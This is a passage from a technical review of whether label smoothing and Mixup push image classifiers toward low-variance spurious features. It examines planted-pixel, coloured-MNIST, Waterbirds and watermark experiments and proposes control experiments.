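That prediction does not carry over to CIFAR-100. With 1,000 images and 3,072 values per image, a linear model can normally match the target exactly on every training image without using the pixel. The smoothed loss then has many minimisers, as Beck and colleagues found for small samples. Theorem 3.6 does not determine which one training will reach, so the failure on CIFAR-100 needs another explanation.

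Planted pixels can also reduce a deep network's accuracy on unmodified images. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) tried to make published images useless for unauthorised training by giving each class its own pattern of scattered values at maximum brightness. The pattern changed only about 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-18 trained on these images got at most 40% of unmodified test images right, compared with over 70% after training on the original images. Strong data augmentation and added noise did not restore the accuracy.

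The result from Evtimov and colleagues shows that a failure on unmodified images is not enough to single out softened labels as the cause. It does not show how a faint cue would affect a network, because they used bright patterns and the pixel in the two-class test is faint.

### ERM fails the pixel test too

The sweeps for label smoothing and Mixup both begin at zero, where the method is plain ERM without weight decay. ERM also fails the pixel test, so the experiment shows that label smoothing and Mixup do not prevent the failure, not that they cause it.

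According to Corollary 3.4, long training on ordinary labels should lead towards the max-margin solution, which puts at least half of its squared weight on the rest of the image. Chidambaram and Ge attribute ERM's failure to Adam and to limited training. This is plausible, and the way Adam works suggests that Adam may also explain much of the failure under smoothing and Mixup.

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is small for the planted pixel because the pixel's value is only 0.1. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so a small gradient can lead to as large a step as a big one. The step size depends mainly on whether the gradient keeps the same sign. Under ERM, every training image pushes the planted pixel's weight upwards, because the pixel always matches the label. The gradients for ordinary pixels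 vary more from batch to batch, which makes Adam's steps for them smaller. Adam therefore favours a constant feature early in training even when the labels are not softened.

Adam's steps are usually no larger than the learning rate, which limits how far the pixel's weight can move. On CIFAR-10, 100 passes in batches of 500 make 2,000 steps, so the weight can reach about 10. Since the pixel's value is 0.1, it can add at most about 1 to a training margin. The margin that label smoothing targets is above 1 for any α below about 0.54, so the rest of the image had to provide part of it, and models trained at those settings cannot have been the pixel-only models the theorem describes. On CIFAR-100 there are only 200 steps, so the pixel can add about 0.1.

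Chidambaram and Ge report that the results were the same for pixel values as small as 0.00001. At that value, a weight of 10 adds only 0.0001 to a training margin, which has practically no effect on the loss. The models must have fitted the training images using the other pixels, yet they still failed on the test images. The more likely explanation is that Adam gave the planted pixel a large weight, although it hardly mattered in training, and that this weight caused the test errors. A preference in the loss for the pixel is a poor explanation.

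ERM may fail on CIFAR-10 for a simpler reason. Corollary 3.4 requires that the rest of the image separate the classes on its own, but a linear model with 3,071 weights may not be able to separate 10,000 photographs of planes and cars perfectly. If it cannot, the max-margin solution has to use the planted pixel, and ERM would rely on that pixel more and more as training continued, whichever optimiser it used. Training without the pixel and checking for remaining errors would help to settle this.

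### Weight decay of 0.0005 is a weak control

Chidambaram and Ge also added a weight decay of 0.0005 to smoothing and Mixup, and the models still failed. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 20 settings in the weight-decay sweep are 0.0053 apart, so the weakest successful setting was about ten times the 0.0005 used with smoothing and Mixup.

That difference in weight decay matters for a feature with no variance. In the combined formula for smoothing with weight decay, a constant pixel of 0.1 contributes to the margin in proportion to 0.01/β, which is 20 at β = 0.0005 but only 1.9 at β = 0.0053. The contribution of a highly variable feature changes much less, because its variance already limits its weight. A weight decay of 0.0053 might therefore stop the smoothed models from relying on the pixel, while 0.0005 might be too small to do the same for ERM.

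The effect of a weight decay of 0.0005 also depends on how the optimiser applies it. If the penalty's gradient is added to the loss gradient before Adam rescales the sum, even a weak penalty can stop the pixel's weight from growing once the loss gradient is small. AdamW, a variant that Chidambaram and Ge used in one of their synthetic checks, shrinks the weights in a separate step. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.0005, it would shrink an existing weight by only 0.5% over 2,000 steps. Anyone who repeats the pixel test should therefore specify which version they use.

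### The pixel becomes stronger at test time

The planted pixel is either 0.1 or −0.1 in training. In an unmodified test image, the same position contains an ordinary red value with a standard deviation of about one. The pixel therefore affects the prediction about ten times as much as in training, even though it no longer indicates the class.

Suppose the rest of the image gives the correct class a margin of 3 on every training and test image, and that the test pixel follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, independent of the class. The table shows the results for different weights on the pixel.

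| Weight on the pixel | Pixel's share of the training margin | Error with the test pixel unchanged | Error with the test pixel set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 14% | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 38% | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 46% | 0% |

With a weight of 10, the model gets three quarters of its training margin from the rest of the image and could classify every test image correctly without the pixel. It still misclassifies 38% of them because the unmodified pixel often outweighs the rest of the image. High test error therefore does not show that a model failed to learn the object.

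The corner of a photograph may also carry some information about its class. In pictures of planes the corner is often sky, which could make its red value higher or lower than in pictures of cars. If planes tend to have the higher value, the test images contradict the planted pattern and the error could exceed 50%. If planes tend to have the lower value, the test would be easier. A model that had learned a good deal about planes and cars could still have an error near 50%, the same as guessing.

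A sudden increase in a feature's strength is a real kind of distribution shift, and a model that fails under it is fragile, but this is a different problem from relying on a spurious feature instead of the intended one. In the linear example with one background and one object, the swapped backgrounds kept the same strength, so the model failed only because of how it had divided its weight between background and object.

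### Digits on coloured backgrounds

Coloured MNIST avoids this change in strength. It adapts Arjovsky and colleagues' dataset of coloured digits, which they used to motivate a method for learning features that remain predictive across environments. Unlike their dataset, it keeps all ten classes.

In the training set, the background of every image is filled with one of ten colours, a different one for each digit. The colours are so dark that they are hard to tell apart by eye, with red, green and blue values no higher than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The test set uses the same ten colours but matches them to the digits in a different order.

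Chidambaram and Ge trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 ReLU units, using the same optimiser and the same three sweeps as before. They trained for 20 passes, which was enough for the loss to roughly level off. Test error was again high for label smoothing and Mixup at every setting, and much lower for weight decay at every setting above zero.

The coloured-background test gives better evidence of reliance on a background than the pixel test. The test colours are no stronger than the training colours, the network is nonlinear, and the digits alone are enough to classify the images well. A network that misclassifies images because the colours were swapped must have used the colours. A coloured background is also closer to a real shortcut than a single planted pixel.

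The comparison with weight decay has the same weakness as before. "Every setting" of smoothing and Mixup includes zero, so plain ERM apparently fails here too. The experiment again shows that weight decay helped and softened labels alone did not, but not how smoothed and unsmoothed networks would compare under strong weight decay.

The result also depends on how faint the colours are. Chidambaram and Ge state that smoothing and Mixup fail with brighter colours too, but that weight decay succeeds only with faint ones. Suppose two backgrounds differ by 8 in one colour channel across 600 pixels. The Euclidean distance between them is 8 × √600, or about 196. This is less than half the distance between a single white stroke pixel and a black one, which differ by 255 in all three channels and are about 442 apart. Digits of the same class also differ in many stroke pixels, so distance alone does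 not determine which feature is easier to use.

Weight decay favours the digit because using the colour takes larger weights. With brighter colours, the digit loses that advantage and all three methods fail. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the meadow may be as bright as the cow and cover more of the image. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether switching from softened to ordinary labels would help with typical photographic backgrounds.

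A high error rate also doesn't show whether the network follows a misleading colour or just guesses. If every colour moves to a new digit, a network that follows the colour completely gets every image wrong, while one that guesses gets 90% wrong. Counting how often the prediction matches the digit that had the same background colour in training would distinguish the two cases.

### Two checks on artificial coordinates

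Appendix C of the published version contains two simpler checks. They are closer to the theorems' conditions because they involve no photographs and no change at test time. The first plots the decision boundaries for the two-coordinate data. Chidambaram and Ge started with common settings: a weight decay of 0.0005 for one model, α = 0.1 for another, and Mixup with every λ equally likely for the third. They then repeated the comparison with stronger settings.

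The smoothed model relied more on the constant coordinate than the Mixup model did. Chidambaram and Ge attribute this to the random mixing weights, which make the Mixup loss harder to minimise.

The second check uses 5,000 points with ten coordinates each, trained with AdamW and the same 20 settings per method as the pixel test. Label smoothing and Mixup reduced the weights on the variable coordinates nearly to zero, but weight decay did not.

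The optimiser helps explain why this check came closer to the theorem. A hundred passes in batches of 500 make 1,000 steps, so AdamW can move each weight by about 5. The five constant coordinates can then provide a margin of about 2.5, close to the smoothing target of 2.94 at α = 0.1. In the two-coordinate check, which used gradient descent, the constant coordinate could provide less than 0.05. Adam's rescaling lets training approach the predicted solution in a reasonable time here, although it complicates the pixel test.

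In the 2024 preprint, Chidambaram and Ge also let the constant coordinates vary between 0.1 and 0.11, and did the same with the planted pixel in CIFAR. The results hardly changed, so the effect does not depend on the variance being exactly zero. But the noise was so small that the ratio μ²/s was still about 1,300 for the nearly constant coordinates, compared with about 3 for the variable ones, so the test does not show whether the preference fades as the variance grows.

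In these data, the constant coordinates are also much smaller than the variable ones. The theorems predict the clearest difference between smoothing and weight decay in this case, so the checks are a fair demonstration of the theory, but they do not separate the effect of variance from that of size.

### Extra channels, with opposite results

In their 2023 experiments with Midpoint Mixup (λ = ½), Chidambaram and colleagues paired each class with another, for example planes with frogs. For every training image of a plane, they drew a random training image of a frog and appended it as extra channels after the plane image's three colour channels, so neither image covered the other.

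They also drew a number t uniformly between zero and one and multiplied the plane by t and the frog by 1 − t, so the stronger one image was, the weaker the other. The test images were at full strength, with zeros in the added channels.

The network was a ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs in batches of 750 with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. The recipe does not list weight decay. "Uniform Mixup" in the table means every value of λ was equally likely.

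| Training method | Fashion MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Mixup | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| ERM | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |

These results are averages over five runs. Both kinds of Mixup had lower error than ERM on all three datasets, but on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the gap between Midpoint Mixup and ERM was about as large as the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, Mixup reduced the error by about 16 percentage points. The preference for low-variance features evidently did not prevent Mixup from learning the intended images in these datasets.

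In the February 2024 preprint, Chidambaram and Ge used the same general set-up with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but replaced the varying images in the added channels with features that were constant within each class. This time, smoothing and Mixup could learn only the added features, while ERM with weight decay could avoid this. The main text of the published version omits this experiment.

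The two constructions differ in more than the variance of the added images:

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Added feature | Random images from one other class | The same feature throughout a class |
| Within-class variance | High | Zero in the main test |
| Ordinary training | No weight decay listed | With weight decay |
| Better method | Mixup | Weight decay |

The 2023 data favour using both images under Mixup because one image gets weaker as the other gets stronger, like the two features in the theory of Midpoint Mixup. If we treat each image as a fixed pattern that varies only in strength, μ²/s is 3 for each, so neither is a low-variance feature. But a model that weights both equally then has a constant output. The real images also vary in content, so a network could only approximate that constant output.

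The test set suits such a model. In training, the real image contributes t to its output and the added channels contribute 1 − t, for a total of 1. At test time, the real image has full strength and the added channels are empty, so the output is still 1. A model that relies only on the added channels outputs zero at test time, so its predictions are no better than chance.

The random strengths also force every method to learn something about the real image. In a tenth of the training images, the added image has less than 10% of its full strength, so a model that uses only the added channels has little information about the class. A constant background doesn't have this effect, because it identifies the class equally well in every image. The random strengths may explain why even ERM did far better than guessing in the 2023 test, with an error of 27.77% on CIFAR-10.

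Chidambaram and colleagues had also tried a version closer to a fixed background. They added synthetic vectors with the same overall size as the images, instead of images from another class. The training error immediately fell to zero and the test errors rose to nearly random levels, so they dropped this version because it did not allow a useful comparison. Adding the spurious image directly to the real one, rather than in separate channels, caused the same problem. These attempts fit the idea that models easily adopt a fixed feature, but they give no evidence that Mixup is especially prone to it.

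In the 2024 preprint's deep network, the methods differed only when the added feature was almost perfectly constant. When Chidambaram and Ge added random noise to the constant features, ERM with weight decay also failed unless the noise was only about a thousandth of the features' scale. The variance argument does not explain this. More noise should make smoothing and Mixup favour the added feature less, but there is no obvious reason for it to make weight decay fail. Chidambaram and Ge suggest that their set-up or choice of weight decay may be responsible, but leave the question open.

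The results of the two experiments can both be correct, because the network is given a different problem in each. But they do not show that variance alone reversed the result. Showing that would require changing only the variance of the added feature, while keeping the same strengths, test images and weight decay for every method.

### Controls that would separate the causes

The easiest way to improve the pixel test is to set the planted pixel to zero in the test images, which removes the clue without making the pixel stronger. If the smoothed and Mixup models then classified the images well, the original failure would have come mainly from the large test values. If they still failed, they had not learned enough from the rest of the image. A second test set could reverse the pixel at its original strength, with −0.1 for cars and 0.1 for planes. Comparing results on the two sets would show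 whether a model cannot classify images without the pixel, or can do so but still follows the pixel when it is misleading.

A full comparison would also train ERM (ordinary labels), label smoothing and Mixup at the same set of weight decay values, ranging from zero to 0.1 and including several between zero and 0.0053. If softened labels cause the reliance on the pixel, the label smoothing and Mixup models should need more weight decay than ERM to recover. If all three recover at about the same value, the published contrast comes from the weight decay rather than the labels.

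Isolating the effect of variance requires changing the noise in the spurious feature while keeping its average strength fixed. For example, adding uniform noise of up to ±1 to a planted value of 1 never flips its sign, but it lowers μ²/s from infinity to 3. If variance is the cause, smoothed models should rely on this feature less as the noise grows, and their reliance should fall more than that of ERM models with the same weight decay.

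The faint pixel is less suitable for this control. It has an average of 0.1 and noise of up to ±0.1. Under the combined formula, with α = 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, its contribution falls by only about a quarter, because weight decay limits the pixel more than its variance does. At the same settings, the contribution of a feature with an average of 1 and noise of up to ±1 falls by a factor of about 33. The formula is only approximate for features that vary this much, but it shows why a stronger feature would give a clearer result.

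Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis on combining several networks, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, offers a useful design for varying image backgrounds. Hidayat placed black MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs and gave each digit class its own set of N backgrounds, with N between 1 and 64. No two classes shared a background, so the background always revealed the class in training, whatever the value of N.

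In one test set, the same photographs appeared behind different digits. Hidayat measured how often a network predicted the digit that the background had accompanied in training. When N was small, a single small convolutional network trained with squared error made that prediction almost every time. At N = 8, the rate fell to 26.9%, and the network got 71.3% of the digits right. A network trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy, so the digits were recognisable.

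These networks were trained without weight decay, label smoothing or Mixup. Repeating the comparison with softened labels would show whether they make a network follow a fixed background more than ordinary labels do, and whether the difference disappears as the backgrounds vary. The test with familiar but rearranged backgrounds suits this best, because in Hidayat's test with unseen backgrounds an error could come from the unfamiliar photograph as well as from the missing clue.

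Using more backgrounds increases the variance, but it also gives the network more photographs to memorise. At N = 8, a larger network got only 13.0% of the digits right in the rearranged test. Hidayat suggests this may be because it could memorise more backgrounds. Adding controlled noise to a single background per class would increase the variance without adding photographs to memorise.

The effect of the loss function should also be measured separately. At N = 8, a network trained with cross-entropy was 33.1 percentage points less accurate on the rearranged backgrounds than one trained with squared error, but at N = 64 it was 2.7 points more accurate. A test of softened labels should therefore use cross-entropy throughout, because the effect of changing the loss could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the labels.

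The remaining control would replace Adam with gradient descent. With the learning rate and number of steps from the CIFAR-10 pixel test, gradient descent could raise the pixel's weight by no more than about 1, since each step adds at most 0.005 × 0.1. All the methods might then pass the test only because training was too short for them to learn the pixel. A fair comparison would train until the loss stopped falling and report the pixel's share of the training margin during training.

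For the linear models, a standard numerical solver could also remove the question of training time. With smoothing or weight decay, the loss is convex and has a finite minimum, which a solver can find to high precision because there are only 3,072 weights. On CIFAR-10, the solver should return the pixel-only model for label smoothing without weight decay. Adding weight decay in small steps would then show exactly when the model starts to rely more on the rest of the image than on the pixel. The solver's results would also show how far the models trained with Adam were from the minimum.

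## How the effect relates to known shortcut failures

In most of the synthetic tests, the added feature matched the class in every training image. Most benchmarks for shortcut learning contain exceptions, such as a duck in a forest. A model may be able to learn the intended feature from these exceptions through ordinary training. The exceptions also make the spurious feature vary within a class, which changes what the variance argument predicts.

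### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The creators of Waterbirds, one of the most common benchmarks, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. According to *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), each class contains more than ten species, and each type of background comes from two categories of scene. The training set has 4,795 images:

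| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), whose table seems to have the two class names swapped. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) confirms that waterbirds on land are the smallest group. In both classes, the background matches the bird in 95% of the images.

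Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported that a ResNet-50 trained with ERM had 97.0% average accuracy but 63.7% worst-group accuracy. The gap can be this large because the average usually weights each group by its share of the training set. With those weights, a model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose 1.2 points of average accuracy.

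The training loss has the same imbalance. Han, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*, write the ERM loss as a weighted sum of group losses, where each weight is the group's share of the data. For Waterbirds, the weights are 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 20% on every waterbird on land, the loss in that group is 1.61, but this adds only 0.019 to the average loss.

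Rarity is only part of the explanation, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. In a balanced dataset with a 95% match, the best model that uses only the background gives the matching class a probability of 95%. Its average loss is 0.20, and three quarters of that comes from the exceptions, so ERM can still lower the loss by fitting them. But a large network can memorise the 240 exceptions without learning to recognise the birds, just as ERM memorised examples with rare features instead of learning those features in Zou and colleagues' simplified network.

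### What the variance argument predicts for a 95% match

The following calculation is not from any of the papers. Let the background feature be 1 on images where the background matches the class and −1 on the exceptions, after multiplying by the label as before. With a 95% match,

μ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

s = 1 − 0.90² = 0.19

μ²/s = 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3

This is the highest ratio any background feature can have at that match rate, if the background depends on the bird only through the choice of land or water. Differences between lakes would only lower the ratio. This limit doesn't apply when the background always matches the bird.

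| Match rate | Exceptions among 4,795 images | Highest possible μ²/s |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 959 | 0.6 |
| 90% | about 480 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 240 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 48 | 24 |
| 99.9% | about 5 | 249 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit |

A ratio of 4.3 is not especially high, since the evenly spread coordinate that serves as the high-variance feature in Chidambaram and Ge's example has a ratio of 4.5.

A variant of the earlier linear example keeps the object, which ranges from 1 to 3 and has a ratio of 12, but replaces the faint background with one that equals 1 in 95% of cases and −1 in the rest, independently of the object. With α = 0.1 and no weight decay, the smoothed model gets about 18% of its average margin from the background, but still correctly classifies every case where the background is −1. The max-margin model ignores the background, because using it would lower the margin of the hardest of those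 cases. If the background always equalled 1, the smoothed model would use only the background.

The background points to the wrong class in 240 training images, which also limits how much a network can rely on it. If the network can turn the bird's varied appearance into a constant internal feature, only the bird lets it match the smoothed target exactly on every training image.

The variance argument therefore predicts little trouble on Waterbirds and the most trouble with cues that have no exceptions. Such a cue might be a seller's watermark on every picture of one product, a studio backdrop that appears with only one class, or a mark from a hospital's X-ray scanner when every sick patient in the training data came from that hospital.

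### Watermarks and scanner marks

The best-known watermark shortcut comes from ImageNet, where some photographs of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a convolutional network, relies on those characters to predict "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) found that the same watermarks affect many other classes and that every network in the study was sensitive to them. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet test images to 49.4% on versions with a watermark.

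These failures support the variance argument less well than they appear to, because a watermark in a collection like ImageNet rarely matches a class without exceptions. Suppose that 30% of carton photographs have the mark and that photographs of a second, equally common class never do. The presence of the mark then has a μ²/s of only 0.2. Even if 90% of the cartons had it, the ratio would be 4.5, about the same as for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Networks evidently rely on watermarks that vary a good deal within a class, so something other than low variance must explain this. They may rely on watermarks because the characters are easy to detect and rare elsewhere.

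Newer models are also vulnerable. *SwordBench* (2026) lists pairs of an image class and a text watermark where the watermark sharply reduces accuracy with CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, three widely used image models. However, the benchmark includes only pairs with a large drop, and its training procedure adds each class's own watermark to the images to make the classifiers more sensitive, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Zhao and colleagues found only weak reliance on watermarks.

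A cue can also identify the class every time and still vary in appearance. In another attempt to make images useless for training, Evtimov and colleagues overlaid each image with a handwritten digit that stood for its class. Each aeroplane, for example, got a different handwritten zero. The watermark's pixels vary within a class, although a network that recognises digits could turn them into a constant feature.

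Medical images are a more realistic setting for exceptionless cues, but the available tests include many exceptions. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), the researchers put symbols on chest X-rays, one for each of five diagnoses. They marked 90% of the training images. Of those, 90% got the symbols for their correct diagnoses, and the other marked images got the symbols for the diagnoses they did not have. A symbol therefore appeared on 81% of the images with its diagnosis and 9% of those without it, which gives a μ²/s of about 1.1. The two test sets are still a good model for other studies. The symbol appears on every image with the diagnosis in one set and on every image without it in the other.

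*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a test in which the hospital is the cue. It combined two collections of chest X-rays so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia came from one source and 90% of the healthy patients came from the other. A feature that identified the source perfectly would have a ratio of at most 1.8. Worst-group accuracy was 50.1% with both ERM and Mixup. Two unrelated methods also scored 50.1%, so this dataset may be a poor way to compare methods.

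Several imperfect cues can together act like a more constant one. If two cues each match the class 95% of the time and their exceptions are independent, weighting them equally gives a combined ratio of 8.5, twice that of either cue alone. UrbanCars, introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, has two such cues, the background and a second object, which both tend to match the type of car. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with ERM was 98.5% accurate on images like those in training. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background contradicted the car, 10.1 points when the second object did, and 61.4 points when both did. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0%.

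Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern with backgrounds and watermarks, where performance with both shortcuts often fell between the results for each one alone. So cues do not always reinforce each other. When they do, several imperfect cues in a photograph could together come closer to the theory's constant background than any one of them would alone.

### Mixup on natural benchmarks

Yao and colleagues compared ERM with plain Mixup, which they used as a baseline for their own method of choosing which pairs to mix. *UMIX* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reprinted some of these results alongside its own. The numbers are averages and standard deviations over three runs, or ten for Camelyon17.

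| Dataset | Task | Possible shortcut | ERM (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Background | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 56.2 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 46.4 ± 0.5 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 67.2 ± 1.2 |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue scan or not | Hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 5.3 |

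The first three rows show worst-group accuracy. The last row shows average accuracy on scans from hospitals not in the training data, because images differ in colour even within a single hospital and Han and colleagues saw no reliable way to define groups.

Mixup was 7.5 points worse than ERM on Waterbirds and 11.2 points better on CivilComments. The differences on CelebA and Camelyon17 were smaller than the spread between runs. Yao and colleagues also tested four other datasets with shifts between training and test data. Mixup was slightly better than ERM on one, slightly worse on two, and 3.4 points worse on RxRx1, a set of cell images from 51 experimental batches.

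Some of these runs used variants of Mixup. On each dataset, Yao and colleagues used the same type of mixing for the baseline as for their own method. Han and colleagues list CutMix for CelebA and Manifold Mixup for CivilComments. Manifold Mixup blends a network's internal representations instead of its inputs. If Yao and colleagues made the same choices, the largest gain in the table comes from a method that Theorem 3.7 does not cover.

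The 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues is broader, covering 20 training methods and 12 datasets, and treats the methods more equally. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random settings, picked the one that did best on validation data and trained with it three more times. In the main comparison, they assumed the spurious feature was unlabelled, so they chose settings by worst-class accuracy.

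Mixup scored higher than ERM on seven datasets, lower on four and the same on one. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM and 60.0% for Mixup. The table shows the seven datasets with the strongest association between the label and the spurious feature, measured by Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one.

| Dataset | Cramér's V | ERM (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
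| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 77.5 ± 0.7 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.41 | 82.1 ± 0.8 | 79.0 ± 0.8 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 0.32 | 50.1 ± 0.9 | 50.1 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.31 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 0.8 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.25 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 66.8 ± 0.3 |
| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | 0.20 | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 30.0 ± 4.1 |
| CivilComments | 0.19 | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 65.8 ± 1.5 |

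Among these datasets, Mixup did best where the association is strongest. It should have done worst there if its preference for constant features had a strong effect. But the test is weak because most of the associations are far from perfect. MetaShift, for example, has roughly equal numbers of cats and dogs, and for balanced data its association of 0.41 corresponds to a μ²/s of only 0.2.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on a nine-class version of ImageNet and tested them on Mixed-Rand, where each image has a background from a random class. This is the benchmark's most direct test of reliance on natural backgrounds. Worst-class accuracy was 76.8% for ERM and 76.9% for Mixup.

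Mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.5 points in one study and raised it by 8.4 in the other, although both used a pretrained ResNet-50. The ERM results also differ between the studies, by 5 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so training details matter about as much as the choice between ERM and Mixup. The 8.4-point gain is uncertain because ERM's standard deviation on Waterbirds in that study was 4.7 points over only three runs.

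The Mixup settings may have contributed. Yang and colleagues drew the parameter a from a range of 1 to 10,000. About half the draws would be above 100, where nearly every blend is close to half and half, so their best model may have used something like Midpoint Mixup. Their list of tuned settings also omits weight decay, which in the linear theory can determine whether a softened label favours the background.

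Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are still standard benchmarks, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses all three. But new papers mostly compare methods designed for spurious correlations, so the 2022 and 2023 comparisons of plain Mixup with ERM remain the most useful.

### Label smoothing is nearly untested

Few studies have directly tested how label smoothing affects worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues did not include it among the 20 methods they compared, and neither Yao and colleagues nor Han and colleagues used it as a baseline. This is surprising because smoothing is easy to add to an existing experiment and the theory's clearest prediction is about smoothing.

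The Mixup results cannot isolate the effect of label smoothing, because Mixup changes the images as well as the labels. The greater variety of inputs could improve performance while the softened labels reduce it. If Mixup and ERM perform equally well, these two effects could be cancelling out, and only the effect of the softened labels would also occur under label smoothing.

### Why a lower worst-group accuracy does not point to variance

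Greater reliance on the background cannot be the main cause of the drop that Yao and colleagues found with Mixup on Waterbirds, if their average accuracy uses the training proportions. That average fell from 97.0% to 81.0%, and images with matching backgrounds would make up 95% of it. The Mixup model must then have misclassified at least 18% of those images, compared with at most about 3% for ERM. A model that relied on the background alone would have classified all of them correctly. The Mixup model may have been poorly trained, or the researchers may have chosen the final model in a way that sacrificed average accuracy.

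Other measures give conflicting results for the same models. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses the gap between average and worst-group accuracy to measure reliance on spurious features. By that measure, Mixup relied less on the background than ERM did, with a gap of 24.8 points against 33.3. But this is hardly an improvement, since both accuracies fell and the gap shrank only because the average fell more.

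Yao and colleagues tried to measure reliance more directly by testing how well another model could predict the background from the classifier's logits. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was 95.0% for ERM and 94.5% for Mixup, which suggests no change in reliance. They also compared the logit distributions of same-class birds on the two backgrounds. The divergence was 1.9 for ERM and 2.9 for Mixup, which suggests that Mixup increased reliance.

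Softened labels could also lower worst-group accuracy without any preference for constant features. In the earlier balanced dataset, where the background matches the class 95% of the time, the best background-only model has an average loss 0.20 above the lowest possible value with ordinary labels. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the difference is only 0.12, because the softened target reduces the penalty for being wrong on the exceptions. Learning from the exceptions therefore reduces the loss by less under smoothing, whether or not the background varies less than the bird.

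Mixup also rarely blends two exceptions, because it pairs images at random and an exception's partner has a matching background 95% of the time. Blending an exception with a typical image may make the exception harder to memorise, which could help, or hide the evidence that the background is unreliable, which could hurt. Han and colleagues suggest more simply that Mixup brings no reliable gain because it leaves the influence of rare groups on the loss unchanged. In Yao and colleagues' results, Mixup's deficit on Waterbirds shrank to 2.4 points when both methods gave rare groups extra weight, so much of the deficit seems to depend on how rare the exceptions are.

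The gain on CivilComments is consistent with the variance argument. The spurious association in that dataset is weak, so the theory does not predict a strong preference for the spurious feature, and the gain could come from better regularisation of the text model.

Varying how often the backgrounds match the birds would be a more direct test. Researchers could train models with ERM, label smoothing and Mixup on versions of Waterbirds with 95%, 99% and 100% matching backgrounds, using one fixed picture of land and one of water, and the same weight decay values for every method. They could then test each model on birds with swapped backgrounds. If variance matters, models trained with label smoothing or Mixup should lose more accuracy than those trained with ERM as the share of matching backgrounds rises. The backgrounds would have to be faint, as in coloured MNIST, or all three methods could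 fail.

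## When the same preference helps, and how labels can be softened selectively

In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, the feature that varied least within a class was always the spurious one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied the opposite case and made the opposite recommendation. They blame shortcut learning on the way ordinary cross-entropy rewards large margins, and propose losses that give all training examples about the same margin. Label smoothing has a similar effect, so their results show when its preference for consistent features helps.

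### A large shortcut and a small true signal

Each example in their artificial data has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The first coordinate is the shortcut. Its sign z matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples, and the factor B makes this coordinate larger than the others. The second coordinate is the true signal, which always equals the label. The remaining coordinates, δ, are random noise with mean zero and variance one.

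Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with ordinary labels, using B = 10 and 300 coordinates. A model with a positive weight on the second coordinate alone would have classified everything correctly. The trained model fitted every training example but got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, and it was still no better than chance after 100,000 passes over the data.

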